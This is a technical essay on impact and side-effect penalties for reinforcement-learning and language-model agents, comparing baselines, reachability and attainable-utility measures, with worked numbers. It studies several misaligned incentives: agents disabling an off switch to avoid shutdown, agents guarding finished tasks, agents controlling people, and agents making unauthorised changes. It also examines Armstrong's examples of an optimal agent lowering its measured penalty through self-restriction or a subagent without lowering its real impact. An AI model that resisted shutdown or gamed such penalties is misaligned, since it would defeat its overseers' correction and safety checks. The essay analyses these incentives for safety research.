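An agent that has been switched off can earn no more of the auxiliary reward, so comparing disablement with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 at γ = 0.9, and 250 at the γ of 0.996 in their experiments. (By their definition of the auxiliary reward, the idle first step should also earn 1, which would make the one-step difference 0 and the problem worse.)

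A rollout corrects this by having the agent idle long enough to compare a future in which it disabled the switch and is still on with one in which it idled past the deadline and is off. In the experiments, an agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, while the planning agent with rollouts left the switch alone and was shut down.

### What the state has to record

The result that one policy can be optimal from every state assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The stepwise penalty meets this condition because the current state and action determine both the likely next states and what would have followed a no-op. The starting-state penalty meets it if every run begins in the same state; otherwise, the state has to record where the run began.

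Under the inaction penalty, an optimal policy generally can't depend on the current state alone. Suppose the agent finds an intact vase beside the belt. In one run, the vase started on the belt and would have broken by now if the agent had done nothing, so an optimal policy puts it back on the belt. In another run, someone had set the vase beside the belt before the agent started, so an optimal policy leaves it there. The room is in the same state in both runs, so no policy based only on that state can be optimal in both.

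If the world is deterministic and every run begins in the same state, adding the number of elapsed steps to the state is enough to make the problem an ordinary MDP again. Otherwise the state has to include the baseline state, which changes as though the agent were idle. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues does something similar, with a value function that depends on both the agent's state and a reference state. Including the baseline state makes the MDP much larger, since 100 states can give up to 10,000 pairs.

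Chance events can also add to the penalty. If the software samples the actual and baseline outcomes separately, a coin toss will differ between them half the time, so even an agent that does nothing will be penalised. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* calls the result a mixture of an impact penalty and a measure of randomness in the environment. In chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a very different outcome from the no-op. Lindner and colleagues warn that at most values of λ the agent will then do nothing, and that at low values it may cause real damage because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from chaos. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions. Both probabilities average over random disturbances that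 would have occurred anyway.

### The open door

Stepwise inaction avoids both interference and offsetting, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action, or at all for doing nothing. But some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. A considerate agent would close the door behind it, which offsets the effect of opening it.

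Suppose the vase breaks one step after the door opens, a broken vase counts as 1, the door's position counts as 0 and γ is 0.9. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.9λ for the predicted breakage, whatever the agent does next. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome. If the measure counts any difference from that default, closing the door incurs a further λ for saving the vase, or 0.9λ after discounting. The total penalty is then 0.9λ if the agent lets the vase break and 1.8λ if the agent saves it. A measure that counts only losses would make the two totals equal, but even then the agent has no reason to use a move to close the door.

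Under inaction since the start, impact is measured against a house with a closed door and an intact vase. Leaving the door open incurs a penalty of λ(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9λ and closing it incurs none, so the agent closes it unless the delay loses more than 9λ in reward. The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. But with this baseline, the agent again puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction avoids this by removing every reason to offset, including the reason to close the door.

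Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the effect's role in the task. Opening the door is only a means of reaching the shop, so the agent should close it afterward. The intact vase beside the belt is a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason someone set the task, so the agent should leave the vase intact. A designer usually rewards the completed task and not each of its consequences, so neither the reward nor the penalty distinguishes the two cases.

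One remedy, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Krakovna's group, is to keep the inaction baseline and reward every state in which the task remains done. In the belt example, suppose the agent earns 1 on every move that ends with the vase off the belt. Keeping the vase safe then returns 10 − 8.1λ, and is the best plan for any λ below about 1.23. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to outweigh the penalty for real side effects of completing the task.
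- Many tasks have no moment of completion and earn reward at various points along the way.
- An agent that goes on earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection is the problem described earlier, that the agent has a reason to guard a finished task. At λ = 0.5, the agent with the vase gains 0.5 on every later step, worth 5 in all, and it would lose this if someone shut it down.

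If rewards are rare, the designer could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. This works in both examples. Rescuing the vase earns the reward, so the new baseline has the vase beside the belt and the agent has nothing to offset. The agent earns nothing on the trip to the shop until it arrives, so the baseline on the way is still the closed house. But if the agent earns reward on every step, the baseline restarts on every step and becomes stepwise inaction again. Damage that is already set to happen when the baseline restarts also becomes part of the new baseline, unless the designer checks for it with a rollout.

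Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited number of steps and compares its results with inaction over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to close the door and confines any bad offsetting to recent effects. They consider reversing old changes more dangerous, since other people may have made decisions that rely on those changes. The compromise still misses damage that appears after the period ends.

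Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent could offset any effect except those that follow from reaching the goal. This matches the distinction between the door and the vase most directly, but it requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal. They leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

### Doing nothing at the wheel

Every inaction baseline treats doing nothing as a sensible default, but doing nothing can be disastrous for an agent in the middle of a task. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drives a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would crash the car. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

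Rollouts can also penalise the agent for driving well, as a commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* observed. Suppose that the car crashes at once if the agent doesn't steer, and that each turn of the wheel followed by inaction postpones the crash by one step. If a crash counts as 1, γ is 0.9 and the measure counts any difference, then the futures with and without the turn differ by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of 0.1λ on every step that it keeps the car on the road, for a discounted total of λ, but no penalty if it lets go of the wheel.

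Starting the baseline at the beginning of the run helps if the car was parked then, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it does not help if a person hands over the controls on a motorway. A designer could replace the no-op with a default known to be safe, such as following the road, but choosing one takes expert knowledge, and such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that has to be solved before impact penalties can be used there.

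Lindner and colleagues also criticise using inaction in the rollout from the agent's own state. An agent that jumps may have planned its landing, but the rollout assumes it does nothing once it is in the air. They suggest having the rollout follow the agent's current policy instead. The penalty would then depend on the policy as well as the state and action, so the designer could no longer treat the penalised reward as fixed while searching for the best policy.

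Armstrong and Levinstein avoided the no-op by asking what would have happened if nobody had ever turned the system on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) expresses this idea simply in an MDP by adding a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. These probabilities need not match those of any action. In the motorway example, they could describe what happens when a person keeps driving.

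Marklund and colleagues use this baseline to judge outcomes rather than to penalise an agent. They call performance detrimental if its expected return, under the designer's true preferences, is below the return without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic, so they add a much lower reference value, the return from a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the baseline towards this value. They consider the world without the agent a useful reference because people have already improved their surroundings and will go on doing so, and because human preferences evolved to fit conditions on Earth, such as the oxygen in the air.

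### Other people's reactions

The choice of baseline affects how far an agent is held responsible for people's responses to its actions. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a shelf to a low table, and a visitor later knocks it over and breaks it. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the vase would still be on the shelf, so the robot incurs a penalty at every step after the vase breaks. An optimal policy may therefore keep the visitor out of the room. This case also falls outside the definition of an interference incentive, because a robot without a task would not have moved the vase.

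With stepwise inaction and no rollouts, the robot incurs no penalty for the visitor's accident, so it has no reason to avoid putting vases where visitors will break them. With rollouts, the result depends on the model of the visitor. If the model predicts the accident, the robot incurs the penalty once, when it moves the vase, and afterwards has no reason to warn anybody. If the model leaves out how people react, the robot could ask the visitor to do the damage without penalty. The same applies to a machine that the robot builds.

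Turner and colleagues intend the stepwise baseline to leave room for people to respond. That is reasonable when the visitor freely decides to move the vase again, but less so when the robot has talked her into it. Penalizing the agent for everything people do in response gives it a reason to control them, but ignoring their responses lets it cause harm through them. To separate free choices from ones the agent induced, designers would need some account of which kinds of influence are acceptable, and an impact penalty was supposed to spare them from specifying such judgements.

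The baseline in which nobody ever turned the system on raises a similar question, because the designers, too, would have done something else instead. They might well have built a different system, whose effects would then be part of the baseline. If they leave this possibility out, they compare the agent with a world that would probably never have existed.

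## How the size of a change is measured

In the two-route example, the designer assigned an impact of 1 to the broken vase and 0.2 to the shifted crate. If she could do this for everything in the room, she could write the penalties directly into the reward and would need no general measure. Krakovna's and Turner's groups instead derive the numbers by comparing what the agent could reach or achieve from the actual state with what it could from the baseline state.

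### Unreachability

The simplest deviation measure in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ over all policies

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a separate discount factor for reachability. A state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. Unreachability is then

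d = 1 − Reach(actual state; baseline state)

With γᵣ = 0.9, moving a crate counts as 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, if the robot can put it back in three moves. Breaking a vase counts as 1 because no sequence of moves restores it. At γᵣ = 1, reachability is the greatest probability of ever undoing the change, so moving the crate counts as 0 and only irreversible changes count.

Unreachability cannot exceed 1, so breaking a hundred vases has the same unreachability as breaking one. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has broken eggs for an omelette has already incurred the full penalty, and burning down the kitchen would not increase it.

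In the box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent's shortest path to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so the room would not be exactly as it was. Both paths therefore have an unreachability of 1, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the longer one.

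Krakovna and colleagues ran their Q-learning agent in this environment with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and a loss of 1 per move. They scored the agent 1 if it took the longer path and 0 if it pushed the box into the corner. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as no penalty. The two measures described next scored close to 1 with all three.

### Relative reachability

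Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(baseline; s) − Reach(actual; s), 0)

Suppose the box room has 100 states, and pushing the box right makes 10 of them unreachable while pushing it into the corner makes 80 unreachable. With γᵣ = 1, the two changes measure 0.1 and 0.8. If the longer path takes two extra moves and the penalty is incurred once, the agent prefers that path when 0.7λ exceeds 2, or when λ is above about 2.9 (ignoring the discount on rewards).

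The formula compares the two situations state by state. An alternative is to measure only how much control the agent has, using empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the future state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase and have as much empowerment as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could fail to penalize destroying the dish. Relative reachability counts the loss of every state that contains the dish, and new states with a vase do not offset those losses.

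### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions other than the task that serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. Krakovna and colleagues write the resulting measure as

d = the average over auxiliary rewards r of |Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(actual)|

where Vᵣ is the optimal value for r. Take γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary rewards, each paid once. The first is 1 for putting flowers in the vase, three moves away, and the second is 1 for reaching the far corner, five moves away. If the robot does nothing, it could still obtain values of 0.81 and 0.656. If it drives through the vase, the first falls to 0, and the second rises to 0.729 because the robot is now a move closer to the corner. The changes are 0.81 and 0.073, which average 0.441.

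Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward per state, each paying 1 for getting there, and with only losses counted. The choice of auxiliary rewards matters a great deal, however. Suppose a room holds ten vases, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. A complete state records for each vase whether it is whole, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states if nothing else varies. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, and breaking a second removes half of the remainder. A designer could instead use ten auxiliary rewards, one for having each vase whole. Without discounting, the measures compare as follows:

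| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one reward per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one vase from ten, but the first vase counts for half of the maximum and the tenth adds only 0.001, so it still has a weaker form of the problem with unreachability. Only the measure in the last column weighs the vases as a person probably would, and it does so because the designer chose rewards that treat each vase separately.

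### Optimal values for other rewards

Both measures consist of optimal values. Reach(x; y) is the V* of state x when the only reward is for reaching y, and Vᵣ is the V* of the auxiliary reward r. Computing the penalty for a single step requires knowing how well a perfect maximiser of each of these rewards could do from the actual state and from the baseline state, even though the agent will probably never pursue any of them. The agent's own task can lead it to states that a perfect maximiser of r might never enter, so the penalty depends on auxiliary policies that are optimal from every state.

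At γᵣ = 1, a broken vase counts as undamaged if an exact sequence of 500 moves would glue it back together, even if no agent anyone could train would find that sequence. At γᵣ = 0.99, the whole vase has a reachability of only 0.007, which is closer to common sense. The definition of POWER has the same problem with the winning lottery ticket.

A learning agent can only estimate these values. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the software initially treated every state as unreachable from every other and raised its estimates as the agent observed transitions. If the agent had not yet found a way to reach a state, that state's estimated reachability was already 0, so permanently cutting it off added nothing to the penalty.

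### Losses and gains

Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while attainable utility as Turner and colleagues define it also counts gains. Turner and colleagues use an argument about shutdown to defend penalising gains, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to do what people want. Suppose the agent would be switched off for correction if it did nothing. If it avoids shutdown, it remains able to earn auxiliary rewards that it would otherwise have lost. This is a gain compared with the baseline of doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone does not count it.

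With γ = 0.9 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, the possible cases are:

| If the agent does nothing | What the agent does | Penalty on losses | Penalty on all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| it stays on | switches itself off | 10 | 10 |
| it is switched off | accepts this | 0 | 0 |
| it is switched off | disables the switch | 0 | 10 |

A penalty on all changes discourages the agent both from resisting shutdown and from shutting itself down.

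Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an environment where the agent could disable an off switch. With the inaction baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses and left it alone when the measure counted all changes. The result depends on how the environment represents an interruption. It did not hold in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

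Penalising gains can hold back an agent whose task is to improve something, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that it may obstruct desirable change more than a penalty on losses would. With the inaction baseline, it also gave the agent a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt in every variant they tried. Researchers differ on whether to penalise gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* averages only the falls in several Q-functions, on the grounds that only negative effects deserve punishment. Ignoring gains is reasonable for spills and breakages, but it gives up the protection that penalising them offers against an agent that avoids being switched off.

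### The AUP reward

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the full method that Turner and colleagues built on this measure. For auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ,

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q*ᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q*ᵢ is the optimal value for Rᵢ given the first action. The penalty is the total change in attainable value compared with a no-op, divided by the value attainable after the no-op.

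In the example with the flowers and the corner, the no-op has Q-values of 0.729 and 0.590, and driving through the vase has Q-values of 0 and 0.656. PENALTY is 0.795, SCALE is 1.319, and their ratio is 0.602. At λ = 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the reward by about 0.40.

Dividing PENALTY by SCALE corrects for the arbitrary size of an auxiliary reward. Multiplying both rewards by 100 changes no optimal policy and leaves the ratio at 0.602. Adding a constant to both rewards also leaves the auxiliary policies unchanged, but this version of SCALE does not correct for it. Adding 1 to both rewards on every step raises each Q-value by 10, which leaves PENALTY the same but lowers the ratio to 0.037. Turner and colleagues avoid this with a second version, in which SCALE is the PENALTY of some mild action. They also prove that Q-learning converges to the right values when the agent learns the auxiliary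 Q-functions and the penalised one at the same time.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the goal.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
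- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. A side effect reduced its score by 2, but the agent never observed this penalty. For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each giving every state a value between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. The model-free agent, which learns from experience without a model of the environment, explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its current best policy for another 2,000, with some random moves. Its learning curves are averages over 50 trials. The planning agents, described in the previous section, used the auxiliary Q-values the model-free agent had learned.

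| | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, model-free | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, planning, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

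The relative reachability agent counted only losses and used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices on both points. The table is therefore stronger evidence for those choices than for measuring change with auxiliary rewards instead of reachable states.

The model-free agent fails Correction because it uses no inaction rollouts and so undercounts the effect of disabling the switch. Raising λ above 1 cures this, but at those values the agent never entered the goal in the other environments. Entering the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. All the auxiliary Q-values for that move are 0, so PENALTY equals SCALE and

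R_AUP = 1 − λ

At λ = 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, finishing causes a net loss, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Because of the scaling, this threshold is the same for any set of positive auxiliary rewards. The scaling also means that the software treats completing the task as just as drastic as the agent's own destruction, because both end the episode.

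### Why random rewards worked

Turner and colleagues found that five auxiliary rewards were enough, even though none of the rewards were related to crates or people. They take this as evidence that the optimal values of different rewards are correlated. Otherwise, one would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose pushing the crate into the corner puts half of the states out of reach, and γ is so close to 1 that only the best reachable state matters. A random reward has a 1/2 chance of having its best state in the lost half, so the chance that five independent rewards all leave the damage undetected is 1/32, or about 3%. If the push put only one state in a hundred out of reach, that chance would be about 95% with five rewards and 74% with 30.

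In practice, γ has to be high but not too close to 1. When γ is low, the auxiliary Q-values depend on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every ordinary step incurs a large penalty. When γ is very close to 1, the agent needs more experience to learn the Q-values. In Options, a γ of about 0.996 worked best.

Random rewards over complete states are also practical only in tiny worlds. An agent can learn from random rewards assigned to a few hundred states, but ten vases alone give 1,024 states and twenty give over a million. Researchers have since tried AUP in the larger SafeLife grids. Turner and colleagues propose basing the penalty on skills the agent already has. An agent trained to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets would keep the three Q-functions, and on a later task it would be penalized for anything that affected them.

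### A reward for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that relative reachability, the 2018 measure, was partly ad hoc. In the 2020 paper they start from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, they may want a robot to put flowers in a vase tomorrow, which it can't do if it breaks the vase today.

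The agent therefore receives an additional reward in each state s:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V*ᵢ(s)

Each possible future task i is to reach one particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. V*ᵢ(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps from s to that goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because γ is interpreted as the chance that the task continues. The designer sets β, the weight on future tasks, as high as possible while the agent still completes the current task. If the only future task is to restore the starting state, the formula reduces to a reward for reversibility.

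Without a baseline, this reward leads to the interference described in the previous section. Suppose a world has two states, one where a dish is uneaten and one where it is eaten, and each state is the goal of one future task. Someone will eat the dish unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.9, the average V*ᵢ is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 while the dish is uneaten, since the agent can still let someone eat it in one step. Once the dish is eaten, the average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. An agent with no other reward would therefore stop anyone from eating the dish.

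Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one is rewarded only when both have reached the goal. If they need N and N′ steps, the value is the expectation of γ to the power of the larger number. In a deterministic world, this equals

min(V*ᵢ(actual), V*ᵢ(baseline))

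Holding on to the dish now has an average value of (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, because the reference agent can never reach the uneaten dish. Letting the person eat has a value of 0.5. In general, the minimum cannot exceed V*ᵢ(baseline), and an agent that does nothing is always in the baseline state, so it attains that maximum for every task at every step. Rewarding this minimum is also equivalent to applying a relative reachability penalty with the same baseline, because that penalty is V*ᵢ(baseline) minus the minimum, and the agent's actions don't affect the first term.

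The proof fails when chance is involved. Suppose a vase falls off its shelf with probability 1/2 unless the agent holds it, and the software simulates the two agents separately. If the real agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 1/4. If it holds its own vase, both survive with probability 1/2. If a task that needs the vase whole and one that needs it broken have equal weight, and breaking it takes one move, the average value is 0.70 for holding the vase and about 0.59 for doing nothing, so the agent has a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues leave the general case with chance to future work.

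The method was tested in the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase in the way, the box environment and two puzzles called Soko-coin. In these puzzles, the agent collects two or three coins, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions they can't be retrieved from. The numbers below are interferences per episode for the sushi restaurant and side effects per episode for the other environments.

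| Additional reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coins disappear when the agent picks them up, so the task is irreversible and the reversibility reward no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid side effects. Krakovna and colleagues checked that every exact agent had converged to the optimal policy for its combined reward, so the first four rows describe optimal behaviour. The last row describes an approximation, in which a small network estimates the value of any goal from any state. It removed most side effects, but left about one per episode in the puzzle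 that was too large for the exact method.

### Whose options, and which ones

The memory problem is general. Exact relative reachability has to store a value for every pair of states, which is over a million pairs for the ten vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and AUP needs only one Q-function per auxiliary reward. Both approaches make the penalty depend more on which states or auxiliary rewards the designer chooses.

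Another objection is that the measures ignore which changes people care about. In the Damage environment, the person disappears from the grid when the agent bumps into them. The AUP penalty responds because the collision changes the attainable auxiliary rewards, just as it would if a crate disappeared. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights (or the distribution of future tasks) from human feedback. This would probably work better than equal weights. But a general measure was attractive because it spared the designer from listing what matters, and the weights bring back much of that work.

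*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. If a strong robot puts a cabinet in front of someone's bedroom door, it loses almost nothing because it can move the cabinet away in one step, but the person inside can't move it at all. An auxiliary reward for the person getting out would not help much, because its optimal value is calculated as if the robot would move the cabinet whenever that was best. The measures would have to include what other people can do without the robot's help.

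### Measures for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, for example to send email or edit a database. It has no list of states to average over. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in evaluations, whereas reinforcement learning researchers built penalties for side effects into the reward.

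*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures impact against what the user permitted. It defines collateral damage as the changes an agent made that the user had not authorised, excluding minor bookkeeping. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. Without those requests, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. The measure doesn't require optimal values or a no-op, but someone has to write down the permissions for every task, and it records breaches without estimating their harm. Instructing three of the models to seek confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points,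 a trade-off similar to that of a higher λ.

Other researchers rate whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call a score between 0 and 1, based on a search for later calls that would reverse it. If a later call is a true inverse, the action scores that inverse's full weight, for example 1. If the later call is a refund that recovers 80% of the loss, the action scores 0.8. An action with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. This measure is similar to unreachability and also fails to capture the size of an irreversible effect, so an email scores 0 whether it goes to one stranger or a thousand.

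Even rating how easily an action can be undone is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, from calls that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were higher. Some ratings differed depending on whether the possibility that an outsider might have seen the change counted. In the paper's recovery tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Deleting a table that the agent had created left the database looking as it had at the start, but also removed a row that someone else had since added. Both repairs are perfect according to the unreachability measure with a starting-state baseline.

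*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from other models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for a cautious default. This removes the assumption of a perfect maximiser, but the penalty can reflect only what those models detect. In a text adventure with a target of 15% for avoidable ethical violations, the method reduced the rate from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same game reward. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell by about a quarter.

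## How an optimal agent can lower the penalty but not its impact

An optimal policy for a penalised reward maximises R − λ · I, with I computed exactly as the designer wrote it. Suppose two plans do equal damage, but the measure assigns one 0.5 less impact. An optimal agent takes that plan even if it earns almost 0.5λ less task reward. So any gap between measured and real impact gives the agent an incentive to exploit it, if the environment contains a way to do so.

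Turner's and Krakovna's groups tested their measures in gridworlds with crates, vases and off switches, where an agent had no way to alter its own abilities or build another agent. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 paper on low impact with Levinstein, worked out what an optimal agent would do if it could do these things. His examples are arguments about perfect optimisers, not observations of trained agents.

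### Two buttons

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot on a grid moves one square at a time or does nothing. It earns the task reward the first time it stands on a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward the first time it stands on a red button. The auxiliary reward is used to measure what the robot could achieve. As in AUP, the penalty for a step is the absolute difference between the auxiliary value attainable after the step and after a no-op, here without scaling and with λ = 1. If the red button is worth 1, its attainable value from n steps away is γⁿ.

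Let γ be 0.9 and the blue button be worth 1.2. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, and both routes to the blue button end seven steps from the red one. The short route takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button. The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button.

On the short route, the attainable value rises from 0.478 to 0.729 and then falls back to 0.478. Armstrong sums the penalties without discounting them, so the total is the rise plus the fall, or 2 × 0.251. On the long route, the value falls to 0.042 and then recovers, so the total penalty is larger.

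Now suppose the robot can, as a free action, bar itself from moving south for the next 31 turns. The fastest way to the red button is then to walk to the column above it, wait for the ban to end and go down three squares, which takes 34 turns. The attainable value drops at once from 0.478 to 0.028, for a single penalty of 0.450. After that, the robot can walk to the blue button without further penalty. To reach the red button, it would have to wait for the ban to end anyway, so a step east and a no-op leave it the same number of turns away.

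| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.015 |
| Long route | 0.009 | 0.872 | −0.862 |
| Bar moves south, then short route | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.066 |

The optimal robot therefore bars itself from going south, and would give up as much as 0.051 of reward to be able to impose this ban. With or without the ban, it walks the same eight squares to the blue button and never presses the red one. The ban changes only the imagined alternatives that the penalty compares each step with.

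The result depends on the numbers chosen. A ban of 31 turns beats the short route only if γ is below about 0.91. If the penalties were discounted like the rewards, the short route would score about 0.16 and the robot would have no reason to use the ban. The starting-state baseline gives a more robust example, with a penalty of |γ⁷ − γⁿ| at each step. Armstrong notes that the robot would then gain from anything that kept it from reaching the red button in fewer than seven turns. A lock that kept it exactly seven turns from the button would reduce every penalty on the short route to zero, at any γ.

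The robot's choice also depends on whether the penalty covers gains or losses of ability. If the penalty covered only gains, the ban would incur no penalty and the robot would score the full 0.517, compared with 0.266 for the short route without a ban. If it covered only losses, the ban would still score 0.066 and the short route 0.266, so the robot would keep its freedom to go south.

### Whether the robot is inconsistent

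Armstrong calls this behaviour time-inconsistent. An agent with exponential discounting carries out the plan it made at the start, so it should never pay to restrict its later choices. Anyone who sells such restrictions can exploit an agent that does pay.

He considered whether the cause was that the stepwise baseline resets at every step or that the penalty contains an optimisation over the agent's own possible actions, and he concluded that it was the optimisation. The penalty contains one because an attainable value is how well the agent could do if it used those actions as well as possible. The penalty can be written as f(μ, A, s, s′), where μ is the environment, A the set of actions available to the agent, s the actual state and s′ the baseline state. If f doesn't depend on A, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and perhaps the previous one, even with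 a stepwise baseline, so removing an action the agent would never take has no effect on its return. If f does depend on A, removing such an action can lower the penalty in every state the agent passes through.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AUP does produce an ordinary reward function, and that an agent maximising such a function is normally consistent. The example looks like an exception only because the model leaves out the ban. If the robot can really bar itself from going south, the state has to record whether the ban is in force, and the reward then depends on that part of the state. The robot's first step east incurs a penalty of 0.053 when it is free to go south and none when it isn't.

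Shah is right about the formal question. Because the state includes the ban, the theorem on optimal policies applies, and the robot never has a reason to abandon the plan it made at the start, unlike the hyperbolic discounter who changes her mind when the $100 comes due. Accepting a one-time loss for a lock that raises the return is also no stranger than buying a tool.

But the behaviour is still unwelcome, as Shah also pointed out, because a designer would not want the penalty to depend on whether the robot has restricted its own actions. Armstrong conceded that the ban can be described either as a smaller set of actions or as a new state in which moving south does nothing, and that the two descriptions are almost equivalent. The robot counts as inconsistent only under the first, though it does the same thing under both. His diagnosis of the cause holds whether or not we call the robot inconsistent.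 It is also awkward for the field, because relative reachability and AUP both consist of optimal values for the agent.

### Building a second agent

If the robot could truly never go south, a designer worried about the red button might be satisfied. The problem is worse when something else can do what the robot has given up. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longest treatment of the subject, the robot can assemble three nearby parts into a subagent, a second robot with the same abilities. The blue and red buttons have the same roles as before.

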